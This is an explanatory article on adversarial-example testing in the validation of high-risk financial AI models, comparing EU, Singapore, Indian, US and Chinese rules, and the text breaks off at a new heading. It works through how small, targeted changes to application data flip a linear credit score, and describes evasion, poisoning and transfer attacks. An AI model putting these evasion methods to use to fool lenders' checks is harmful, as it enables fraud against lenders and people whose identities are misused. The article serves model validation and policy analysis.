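# Adversarial example testing in the validation of high-risk AI systems in finance

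## Adversarial examples and the validation of high-risk models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would judge the input normal and its true answer unchanged. In the standard illustration, an image classifier recognises a photograph of a panda, but labels it as another animal after someone shifts its pixels in a particular pattern, by amounts too small to see. Banks and insurers use models of the same general kind to decide who gets a loan, which payments to stop and whether a selfie matches a passport photograph. Before such a model goes into use, people who did not build it check whether it is fit for its purpose, which the industry calls validation. It is unsettled in financial supervision whether validation should include deliberate attacks, at least for the systems that could do the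 most harm.

In symbols, let x be the input (a list of numbers), f(x) the model's decision, y the true answer and δ the change that the attacker makes. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x) = y, but f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and y is still the true answer for x + δ. The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change that a test allows the attacker. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) has much the same definition, with the size written as a distance between the original input and the altered one. The condition about the true answer has no formula behind it. Someone has to judge whether it holds, and for financial data that judgement is difficult.

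Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered and named adversarial examples in image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier mislabel an image it had classified correctly, and found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% right when random noise made them barely readable, but 0% when the changes were tailored to fool it, even though those changes were about one-sixteenth as large. So a bank that tests a model on noisy or unusual records learns little about how it would perform against someone who deliberately chooses changes to fool it.

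Simpler models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists spam filters among the early targets, in 2004. Those filters were linear classifiers, which added up weighted pieces of evidence and compared the total with a cutoff. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers have the same problem as deep neural networks, although people have often thought it specific to the latter. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a plain linear classifier failed completely at an average change of 0.062, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. Two small neural networks failed at 0.058 and 0.065. Many lenders' scorecards are also linear, and a single scorecard is enough to show the arithmetic behind an adversarial example.

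### A credit score that small changes reverse

Take a score with three features: income (weight 1.2), the share of a credit limit already in use (−0.8) and years in the current job (0.5). The lender standardises each feature, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average applicant. An applicant falls 0.3 points short of the cutoff, and the lender declines her. Now raise her income by 0.12 standard deviations, lower her credit use by 0.12 and lengthen her time in the job by 0.12. The score rises by

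0.12 × (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.12 × 2.5 = 0.30,

which takes her exactly to the cutoff and reverses the decision. If incomes among applicants have a standard deviation of £20,000, the first of these changes comes to £2,400 a year.

The 0.12 is the gap, 0.3, divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 2.5. The same division works for any linear score, provided that the budget applies to each feature separately. Of the eight ways to move three features up or down by 0.12, only this one closes the gap. The next best moves the time in the job in the wrong direction and gains 0.18. With thirty features whose weights had the same average size, the sum would be 25, and a shift of 0.012 in each feature would be enough.

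An attacker who can change only one feature has to change it by more. If that feature is income, it would have to rise by 0.25 standard deviations. A budget therefore means little unless the tester says whether it limits the change in each feature, the number of features changed, or a total across features.

### What "normal" means in a row of data

A person looking at an altered photograph of a panda can tell at a glance that it still shows a panda, and sees nothing odd about the picture. NIST explains that attackers of image classifiers keep their changes small so that a human will still recognise the image correctly while the classifier fails.

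A changed row of data counts as normal if it is a *feasible input*, meaning that it obeys the rules of the data and a real customer could submit it. Whether a person would notice the change does not usefully limit its size. A loan officer who reads an income of £32,400 for an applicant who earns £30,000 notices nothing, but would also notice nothing at £45,000, since plenty of people earn that. Changes are instead limited by rules such as that a 24-year-old cannot have spent fifteen years in a job, the parts of a balance must add up to the total, and a count of past defaults changes only in whole numbers, so it cannot shift by 0.12 standard deviations. NIST describes two research groups in network security who applied attack methods from continuous data, such as images, and produced records that could not exist.

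The true answer to a loan application is whether the borrower would repay. The lender learns this only years later, and never learns it for the people it declines. Some changes to an applicant's data also change the true answer along with the score. If an applicant pays down her credit card, her credit use falls, she becomes a somewhat better risk, and the higher score is correct. If she overstates her income by £2,400, her risk is unchanged and the higher score is an error. Only a dishonest applicant has submitted an adversarial example, even though the model may receive identical numbers from an honest one.

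A tester who has only the data table can therefore count how many decisions flip, but cannot tell which flips are mistakes. Some flips are unavoidable, because any rule with a cutoff treats people just above it differently from people just below it. A model that never reversed a decision after a small change would have to give everyone the same decision. The reversal in the worked example becomes a weakness of the lender's system when someone can easily cause it without changing the facts behind the numbers.

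### Attacks and threat models

Adversarial examples belong to *evasion*, the class of attacks that alter the input to a finished model. *Poisoning* attacks instead corrupt the data from which the model learns. For instance, a fraud ring might take out and repay a series of small loans in a particular pattern so that the next version of the model learns to treat that pattern as safe. Testers can look for evasion by attacking the finished model, but to guard against poisoning they need to examine where the training data came from. NIST also catalogues attacks that extract private information from a model or stop it from working.

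Attackers differ in what they know about a model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal weights, and can calculate the best change directly, as in the worked example. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A numerical score shows the attacker whether each attempt came closer, while a yes or no reveals much less. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as worth studying because they show how a system holds up against the worst case. In a *grey-box attack*, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the model uses but not their weights. This case fits finance because applicants can see most of what the lender asks about on the application form.

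Keeping a model secret gives it limited protection against adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fairly large share of the examples they made for one network also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. An attacker can therefore build a stand-in model, make examples that fool it, and submit them to the real one. The effect varied widely, though, and among their digit classifiers, examples made for one model caused error rates of 2% to 87% in another.

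A *threat model* describes what the attacker in a particular test wants, knows and can change, and how many attempts they can make. For the declined applicant, it might be as follows. She wants an approval, and no other error would help her. She knows which questions the form asks but not the model's weights. She can misstate her income and her time in the job, but not her credit use, which the lender gets from a credit bureau. She can submit two or three applications before someone notices.

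With credit use out of her reach, the weights she can exploit sum to 1.7, and she needs shifts of about 0.18 standard deviations. If the lender also checks income against payslips, only the time in the job is left, with its weight of 0.5. It would have to grow by 0.6 standard deviations, five times the original figure, even though the model is the same. The payslip check is a *compensating control*, a safeguard outside the model that reduces the harm from a weakness in it. A test that ignores such controls measures the model without the lending process around it.

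### Two ways to count the damage

Testers usually summarize an attack with one of two figures. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack changes the decision, counting only inputs the model handled correctly before the attack. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. One model can do better than another on the first figure and worse on the second, as these invented results show.

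| Model (1,000 test cases each) | Right before the attack | Cases attacked | Decisions changed | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model A | 900 | 900 | 180 | 20% | 72% |
| Credit model B | 700 | 700 | 35 | 5% | 66.5% |
| Payment-fraud model | 998 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 99% |

The attack succeeds far less often against model B than against model A, but model A still gets more cases right under attack because its ordinary accuracy is much higher. When the attack is tried on every case the model had right, as it is for A and B, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

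Accuracy is even more misleading for the fraud model. Of its 1,000 payments, 10 are fraudulent, and without an attack the model stops 8 of them. Fraudsters disguise only those 8, since they have no interest in the 990 legitimate payments. All 8 then go through, and accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99%. The model now stops no fraud, but someone who read only the last column would approve it. When an attacker wants one particular kind of error, the attack success rate on the cases that matter to the attacker is more informative than accuracy. A report needs both figures and the counts behind them.

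### Who validates a model

In a bank, model validators would produce and judge such numbers. The Reserve Bank of India's consultation draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), defines a validator as a person or function independent of those who develop, own or use the model. It places validators in the second of three "lines of defence", between the model's owners, who are responsible for it day to day, and internal audit, which checks that the first two lines do their work. In Britain, independent validation is one of five principles in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), its statement on how banks should manage model risk.

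The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. The regulators add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank arranges its departments. A validator who finds a serious weakness but cannot delay the model's launch lacks the necessary standing, even with a separate reporting line.

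The Federal Reserve divides model validation into conceptual soundness (whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense), outcomes analysis (how the model's outputs compare with what happened) and monitoring once the model is in use. Validation generally begins before the model is first used. All three parts can miss adversarial examples. Outcomes analysis relies on the inputs that customers happened to send, and a successful evasion looks like an ordinary approval until the loan fails, then like an ordinary default. Finding the weakness before it is exploited requires a deliberate search.

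How thoroughly validators can search for adversarial examples depends on their access to the model. They can run white-box attacks on a model the bank built itself, but often not on a purchased one, because vendors may withhold the code, data and method, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges. The validator is then in much the same position as a black-box attacker. The Reserve Bank of India would require firms to validate purchased models themselves, even if the vendor supplies a certificate, and to ensure by contract that they get enough documentation to do so.

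### Risk tiers, and which systems reach the top

A large bank has too many models to examine all of them closely, so it sorts them into tiers and spends most of its effort on the highest tier. Under the Reserve Bank of India's scheme, a model's tier guides how intensively and how often validators examine it, and who may approve it. A model in the high tier needs the consent of the board's risk committee.

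Materiality is the main criterion. The Federal Reserve assesses it by exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, such as the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose weighs more heavily when the model is used to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk. Complexity is another criterion, on the reasoning that people understand and oversee complicated models less well. Seven respondents to a British consultation objected that the proposed tiering rules considered too many factors. The Prudential Regulation Authority made concessions on the details, but in *PS6/23* (2023) it still expects at least one measure of complexity.

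Supervisors in Asia also consider reliance when they assess AI systems. Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of recommendations by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, describes reliance as how much autonomy the bank grants the AI and how involved humans are. A score that a loan officer weighs among other evidence ranks lower than the same score when it automatically triggers a refusal. The authority has since proposed guidelines based on impact, complexity and reliance. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, it was still reviewing the responses after the consultation closed on 31 January 2026.

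How a firm combines the criteria can determine whether a model is examined rigorously at all. The Reserve Bank of India warns against letting one factor cancel another, so that low complexity does not greatly lower the rating of a highly material model. The three-feature score, for example, is very simple, but it might govern a whole loan book, and an attacker can work out the best change to its inputs on paper.

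The Singapore proposal, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes it, also separates the risk before controls from the risk that remains after them. If a lender ranks its credit model by the remaining risk and counts the payslip check as a control, the model may drop to a tier with lighter tests even though nobody has tested whether a forged payslip would get past that check.

Firms set the boundaries between tiers themselves, so there is no single list of top-tier systems, but some uses recur. Credit decisions are among the higher-risk applications in the Singapore draft, according to BABL AI's *MAS Unveils Draft AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*. The Prudential Regulation Authority names financial-crime, anti-money-laundering and electronic trading systems as examples of highly complex calculation systems that could materially affect a firm's finances. Insurance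 underwriting, in which a model helps decide whom to cover and at what price, qualifies on the same grounds as lending. NIST describes face recognition as an entry point to critical systems, and someone who gets past an identity check can go on to commit fraud, even though the check itself handles no money.

Materiality, complexity and reliance describe how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be for people to catch, but not whether anyone has the motive or means to cause one. A model that a bank uses to calculate its own capital can be in the top tier even though outsiders never handle its inputs, whereas an identity check always takes its input from the person whose honesty is in question.

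## The case for requiring the test by rule

Ordinary validation measures how a model performs on the inputs it is likely to receive, while an attacker looks for the input on which it performs worst. People who want adversarial testing to be compulsory for high-tier systems cite this difference. They also argue that firms left to themselves will test too little, because each firm pays for its own testing while part of the benefit goes to customers and other firms.

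### Sampling and searching

For a customer picked at random, the two kinds of error are

ordinary error = P( f(x) ≠ y )

error under attack = P( f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ).

A model's error under attack is at least as large as its ordinary error, because the attacker can always leave an input unchanged. The ordinary error does not limit how much larger the error under attack can be.

The thirty-feature scorecard shows how much random and adversarial testing can differ. If all thirty weights are equal in size and an applicant again falls 0.3 points short, she reaches the cutoff when every feature moves by 0.012 standard deviations in the direction that helps her. There are about 1.07 billion ways to move thirty features up or down by that amount, and only one raises her score enough. A validator who tried a million of them at random would have about one chance in a thousand of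 finding it. Someone who knows the weights can find it immediately from their signs.

Random trials succeed more often as the budget grows. With shifts of 0.024, only 23 of the 30 features have to move the right way, and about one random trial in 380 succeeds. A validator who runs thousands of trials at that budget would see the problem, but would not learn that someone who searches can succeed with half the budget.

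Ordinary applicants do not coordinate, so a lender with a stable error rate can predict roughly how many bad loans it will make and price them in. But once one person finds a combination of answers that gets a bad application approved, they can reuse or sell it, and the lender then makes the same mistake many times.

Sampling therefore cannot replace a search for the worst input. But a supporter of compulsory testing also has to show, separately for each kind of system, that someone would make the effort to submit that input and could do so within the constraints on the data.

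### Who pays for the test and who gains

The incentive argument is the standard economic argument about external benefits. Let C be the cost of the test, B the expected losses it prevents, and s the share of those losses that would have fallen on the firm. The firm gains from testing only if sB > C, but society as a whole gains if B > C. In an invented example, a test costs £200,000 and prevents £600,000 of expected losses, a quarter of which would have fallen on the firm. The firm would spend £200,000 to save itself £150,000, so it skips the test, and others bear £450,000 of expected losses.

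Adversarial testing can benefit people outside the firm that does it, including anyone whose identity a fraudster might use to open an account and the victims whose money would then pass through it. It can also benefit other firms. If ten lenders buy the same identity check from one vendor, a lender that pays to find a weakness in it helps the other nine, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. Even lenders with different models can benefit, because adversarial examples made for one model often work against another.

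Competition also discourages banks from testing voluntarily. Customers cannot see how well a bank's models resist attack, so they cannot reward a bank for testing them. A bank that tests launches its product later than a rival that does not, and it has little to show for the delay if the test finds nothing. A rule that binds every firm removes this disadvantage. It should also help banks get access to vendors' models, because a vendor can refuse one customer more easily than the whole market.

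The strength of this argument depends on s, which varies a great deal between systems. When a borrower overstates her income and defaults, the lender bears most of the loss, so it already has a strong reason to look for the weakness. An identity check is a better candidate for a rule because so much of the harm falls on others.

A legislator could also raise s directly by making firms liable for losses. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. This gives both firms a reason to improve their fraud models without a regulator prescribing the tests. Liability works less well when nobody can trace a loss to the model that allowed it, as is often the case after a successful evasion.

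European financial law already has a precedent for requiring firms to test their systems by having them attacked. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the firms that supervisors select as most significant must generally have testers attack the live systems that support their critical functions at least every three years, using the methods of real attackers. The testers mostly try to gain unauthorized access, though, which someone does not need in order to send a credit model a misleading application.

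### How binding the existing texts are

The force of a testing provision depends on whether it appears in a law, a supervisory expectation or a voluntary standard. A firm that breaches a law can be fined. Failing to meet a supervisory expectation does not in itself lead to a fine, but an examiner can ask the firm why it fell short, and the answer may affect how closely the supervisor watches it. A voluntary standard binds only those who adopt it or agree in a contract to follow it.

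| Text | Force | Issued | Testing provisions apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | 2024 | 2 December 2027 for the listed financial uses |
| Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management | Supervisory expectation | 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2028 |
| India's guidance on model risk | Supervisory expectation | Draft June 2026, final 3 December 2026 | No date set |
| China's JR/T 0221-2021 | Voluntary industry standard | March 2021 | March 2021, for those who adopt it |

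### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the only binding law among the four, and it explicitly covers adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(5) covers attacks specific to AI, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" ("adversarial examples or model evasion"). Technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate". The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops the system or has it developed and puts it into use under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore a provider. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

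Article 15 requires defences, but the duty to test comes from Article 9. The provider must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, and the testing must ensure that the system meets the Act's other requirements, including Article 15. If evasion is a realistic threat to a credit model, it is hard to see how its provider could ensure this without attacking the model. But this requirement is inferred from two articles, and a lender could dispute it by relying on the words "where appropriate", for example by arguing that it verifies every figure an applicant could falsify.

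The legislators were more direct elsewhere in the Act. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to conduct and document "adversarial testing", but no article expressly requires the same for a lender's credit model.

The fifth paragraph also leaves unclear whose conduct it covers. It protects systems against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. That phrase fits a hacker, but it is less clear whether it fits a loan applicant who lies on a form the lender invited them to fill in. The express mention of adversarial examples favours the wider reading, since applicants are the people best placed to submit them, but a lender could still argue that applicants are not "unauthorised".

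Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. For finance, the main entries are systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score, and systems for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The list also leaves out loans to companies and motor insurance. It does not cover the selfie check, because the biometrics entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

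Fraud detection and identity checks face people who are trying to deceive them every day, yet both fall outside Article 15, so the list nearly reverses the priorities of anyone worried about adversarial examples. It makes more sense given its purpose of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. From that point of view, an unfair refusal of credit harms the applicant, while a missed fraud is mainly the bank's problem. The incentive argument supports requiring the test for systems whose failures harm many outsiders, but the legislators drew up their list with a different harm in mind.

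An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the start of the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties do not apply to a system already in use when they begin until someone significantly changes its design, so an old scorecard could remain exempt for years.

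Late technical standards caused much of the delay. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that would turn the Act's general wording into specifications, with a deadline of April 2025. These standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. The bodies missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management. Robustness and cybersecurity were still to come, and the bodies were by then aiming for the end of 2026.

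Until such standards are in force, providers have to decide for themselves what Article 15 requires. Article 9 calls for testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but the provider defines them. For credit and insurance systems, the provider also carries out the formal assessment of compliance without an outside body. A lender could therefore choose a weak attack and a generous threshold, pass the test, and declare its own system compliant.

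### Singapore

Singapore's guidelines cover the systems that the AI Act leaves out. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore expects controls that include testing and cybersecurity. How extensive and sophisticated those controls are should depend on the institution's exposure to risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives credit decisions and insurance underwriting as uses that need more stringent scrutiny, while a basic policy is enough for AI that proofreads emails.

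Institutions have two years to prepare for the testing provisions. Board oversight and the means of assessing risk come first, in October 2027. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* places evaluation, testing and cybersecurity in the second phase. In the authority's own scheme, guidelines are statements of good practice, although the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists both phases as "requirements" that enter into force. A firm that departs from the guidelines commits no offence and pays no penalty, but the authority may consider the departure when it assesses the firm's risk.

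It is less certain how the guidelines treat adversarial examples. Under the November 2025 proposal, testing should be proportionate to the risk materiality of each use, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. For generative AI, which produces text or images, Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* adds that testing should pay more attention to "vulnerabilities", alongside made-up answers, bias and data leaks. The three newspapers' accounts of the final guidelines do not mention adversarial examples, but this is weak evidence that the guidelines omit them, since a news report would seldom list types of test. The authority knows of the method, because its 2024 review of bank practice referred to adversarial simulations, according to Digital Policy Alert.

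If the final wording is as general as those summaries, an examiner who finds that a bank never tested its credit model with adversarial examples would have to argue from proportionality that a material model needs demanding testing, and that demanding testing includes adversarial examples. The bank could reply that it ran a different demanding test. Supporters of a rule want to avoid this dispute by requiring the adversarial test explicitly.

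### India's draft and final guidance

The Reserve Bank of India's June 2026 draft came closer to telling firms to attack their own models. Under paragraph 54, firms should test how AI models behave in unusual or stressed situations, to ensure that vulnerabilities do not arise under "edge cases, abnormal inputs, manipulations, and adversarial conditions". Paragraph 55 called for "red-teaming or equivalent testing", in which people act as attackers, particularly for models that deal with customers or generate content. For models that customers or other outsiders can reach, paragraph 59 called for controls against "adversarial inputs" and against prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text that a language model reads.

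Even so, a bank could have followed all three paragraphs without searching for an adversarial example. Paragraph 59 covered defences but did not call for a test of them. "Adversarial conditions" in paragraph 54 is a looser phrase than "adversarial examples", and a bank might have satisfied it with a batch of corrupted records and a few forged documents. Such a test has some value, but the tester only samples bad inputs and does not search for the worst ones.

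One item under paragraph 54 came close to the mathematical definition. It provided that a model's outputs should not vary excessively, or without explanation, when its inputs are similar, which is a condition on f(x) and f(x + δ) for small δ. But the draft did not specify how a firm should choose the similar inputs, and a validator who chose them at random would have passed the thirty-feature scorecard almost every time.

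The draft also did not specify who should run the adversarial tests. Its validation chapter required independence and covered a model's inputs, soundness, performance and fit with its intended use. The passages on adversarial testing were in a separate part on AI and applied to the firm as a whole, so developers could have tested their own model and reported that it withstood the attacks.

The final guidance of 3 December 2026 is looser. The Indian business newspaper Mint reports that the central bank set no timetable and declined to prescribe the uniform validation standards that some respondents had suggested. The bank also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude fixed rule-based systems that use no statistical or similar technique. A scorecard whose weights come from past loan data still counts as a model, but a hand-written rule that blocks large transfers to new payees may not,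 even though a fraudster can get round it by sending several small ones. Firms must still manage the risks of such a system if it is material to their business.

Mint reports that firms must still assess the risks arising from the behaviour of AI models and put safeguards in place, so the opening of paragraph 54 survived. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, adds that models that generate content or act on their own need measures to deal with variation in their outputs. She also lists output stability and robustness among the properties a firm can check when it cannot see inside a purchased model. Neither article mentions adversarial conditions, red-teaming or adversarial inputs. Two news articles are not enough to show that the central bank deleted the passages on these subjects, but they do not support the case for compulsory testing.

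### China's standard for financial algorithms

The People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, has issued a standard for AI algorithms in finance, JR/T 0221-2021. The letter T marks it as recommended, so firms are not obliged to use it. Its stated scope is broader than that of the other texts. It covers basic requirements, evaluation methods and criteria for judging the result, for an algorithm's security as well as its accuracy, performance and explainability.

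A document of that design could prescribe an attack and a result, which the others do not, but its declared scope alone does not establish that it does. A security evaluation might require the evaluator to generate adversarial examples, or only to check that the developer has considered them. Only the first requirement would be a precedent for the compulsory test.

### A required test without a required score

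The AI Act and the Indian draft do not specify an attack method, perturbation budget or pass mark. There is good reason to omit at least the pass mark. Suppose a rule allowed an attack success rate of no more than 5%. The declined applicant in the three-feature example reaches the cutoff when each feature moves by 0.12 standard deviations. At 0.10, her score rises by 0.25 and the lender still declines her. A lender with many applicants about as far from the cutoff could therefore pass or fail depending on the budget it chose.

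If a supervisor also prescribed the budget, no single figure would suit every feature. In the same example, 0.10 standard deviations of income is £2,000 a year, and an applicant can easily overstate their income by that much. The same shift in a count of past defaults is impossible. Under a common budget, some lenders would have to defend against impossible changes, while others could ignore changes that any applicant can make.

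The most defensible rule is therefore fairly modest. It would require firms to have people independent of the developers attack high-tier systems before the firms use them. These testers would have to base the attacker's assumed knowledge and budget on how applications or payments actually reach the system, and record what they tried along with the counts. The firm would still decide what result is good enough, and the supervisor could use this evidence to question that decision.

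A rule requiring adversarial testing deals with only part of the incentive problem. A firm that would rather find nothing can run a weak attack and truthfully report that the attack failed. To enforce the rule, a supervisor would need examiners who can tell a weak attack from a strong one.

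## The case for leaving the choice of tests to the institution

A supervisor can also decline to name any test, as American bank regulators have done. Their guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, contains no compulsory tests, and they will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it. Supporters of this approach accept that someone may attack a model, but they argue that the bank knows better than a rule-writer where each model is likely to fail, and that a bank required to run a named test will run it and not look for other weaknesses.

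### Why supporters distrust a named test

The American Bankers Association, the main US banking lobby, told the White House in October 2025 that banks' existing obligations cover nearly all the risks of AI, and asked for voluntary standards and certification (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform*, 2025). In March 2026 it and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wrote to NIST about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. They asked for examples of validation that firms could tailor "by risk and operational context" (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, 2026). In the journal's accounts, neither letter deals with adversarial examples, but the same reasoning applies to testing for them.

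No single attack or perturbation budget suits a bank's credit scorecard, its selfie check and its capital model, though all three are top-tier systems. An attacker can falsify the few fields on the form that feeds the scorecard, and can change every pixel the selfie check receives through the camera, but he cannot reach the capital model at all. Validation methods are also unsettled. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, listed "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems of advanced AI in its spring 2026 risk report, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

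This is a good argument against prescribing which attack to use. It is weaker against a rule that lets the testers choose the attack, because they could deal with the capital model in one paragraph.

Regulators as well as banks worry about box-ticking. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, told Congress in December 2025 that the agency was returning to "examiner judgment, not arbitrary checklists" (Tunstall, 2025, *Supporting Community Banks, Comments From Comptroller Gould*). If a rule named a particular attack, vendors would sell software that runs it and developers would tune their models to resist it. More models would pass, but a slightly different attack might still work on them.

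Something similar happened with the American agencies' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers. The agencies' own account, summarised in The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, is that the guidance set out principles but banks often read it as a list of requirements, and some applied heightened oversight to every supplier regardless of risk. The agencies gave this account in support of a deregulatory proposal, so it is not neutral evidence. It can also be used to argue against leaving the choice of tests to institutions, because if banks turn even flexible guidance into a checklist, guidance that omits attacks may produce a checklist that omits them too.

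Relying on examiners' judgment also requires experienced examiners. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* agrees that bank examinations had become somewhat of a "check-the-box" exercise, but adds that staff cuts have left the agencies with fewer experienced people. An examiner with little technical training can at least see when a required test is missing, but if the test isn't required, she has to argue for it herself.

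### The American guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the revised guidance together on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped model validation in American banks since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring, as it explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

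The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models may need it too. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) points out that SR 11-7 had no such threshold. The OCC had already told banks below that size that it would not criticise them solely for how often or how broadly they validate their models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

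The threshold makes sense if the concern is the danger a model poses to the bank itself. It fits the argument about benefits to others outside the bank less well, because hundreds of banks below $30 billion could depend on one vendor's identity check.

The Federal Reserve states that the guidance contains no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and that non-compliance with it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) has the same sentence, but with the word "alone" after "guidance". A footnote to the joint text explains that supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that never tests its fraud model with adversarial examples therefore breaks no rule in the guidance. If fraudsters later defeat the model on a large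 scale, the supervisor could argue that the omission was part of an unsafe practice, but only after the losses have occurred.

The agencies mention possible tests such as trying the model on records that the developers held back or that date from a later period, comparing different assumptions, checking data quality, and benchmarking against other models. Developers may run the tests themselves, and validators then judge the quality and extent of the evidence. A bank with an urgent need may even use a model before validation is complete, if it considers suitable controls such as limits on the model's use.

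None of this involves an attack, and the text does not mention sensitivity analysis, which measures how far the output moves when an input changes. The omission is a real change from SR 11-7, in which regulators advised banks to check the effect of small input changes where this suited the model, and warned that unexpectedly large effects could indicate instability. That was close to advising a search for adversarial examples, but without an attacker. A validator who wants to run such a search today has to rely on the general principle that more material models warrant more rigorous testing. Banks can still use sensitivity analysis, and many probably will.

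The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves. In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026).

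In April the three agencies promised that "in the near future" they would publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. The request was still being planned in mid-June, when Channel NewsAsia's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and identity checks but had not yet prescribed anything. There is no sign that the request had been published by the end of November.

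The OCC partly filled the gap on its own. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for examiners on "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the framework includes adversarial and red-team testing among its examples of evidence that a bank's controls work. The framework creates no new expectations, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes its language as largely permissive, covering what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

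The OCC regards the framework as more applicable to generative AI and agents, and leaves other models to the April guidance. The framework's illustrative tiers rank real-time credit decisions as critical, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Yet a bank that makes those decisions with a conventional statistical model would look mainly to the April guidance. That guidance does not mention adversarial testing, even though applicants can attack such a model using only the application form.

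The US Treasury released a voluntary risk framework for AI in financial services in February 2026. It adapts NIST's general framework to the sector and emphasises accountability, transparency and resilience, according to Market Realist's *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*. A bank could pursue these broad aims with many different tests.

British and Canadian supervisors also let firms choose their tests, but they keep more influence over the choice because they can count a firm's departure from their guidance against it, which the American agencies have said they will not do. The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The Authority expects these banks to use sensitivity analysis to establish the range of conditions in which a model performs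 acceptably. Canada's Guideline E-23, which the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions completed in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning.

### What the usual tests find

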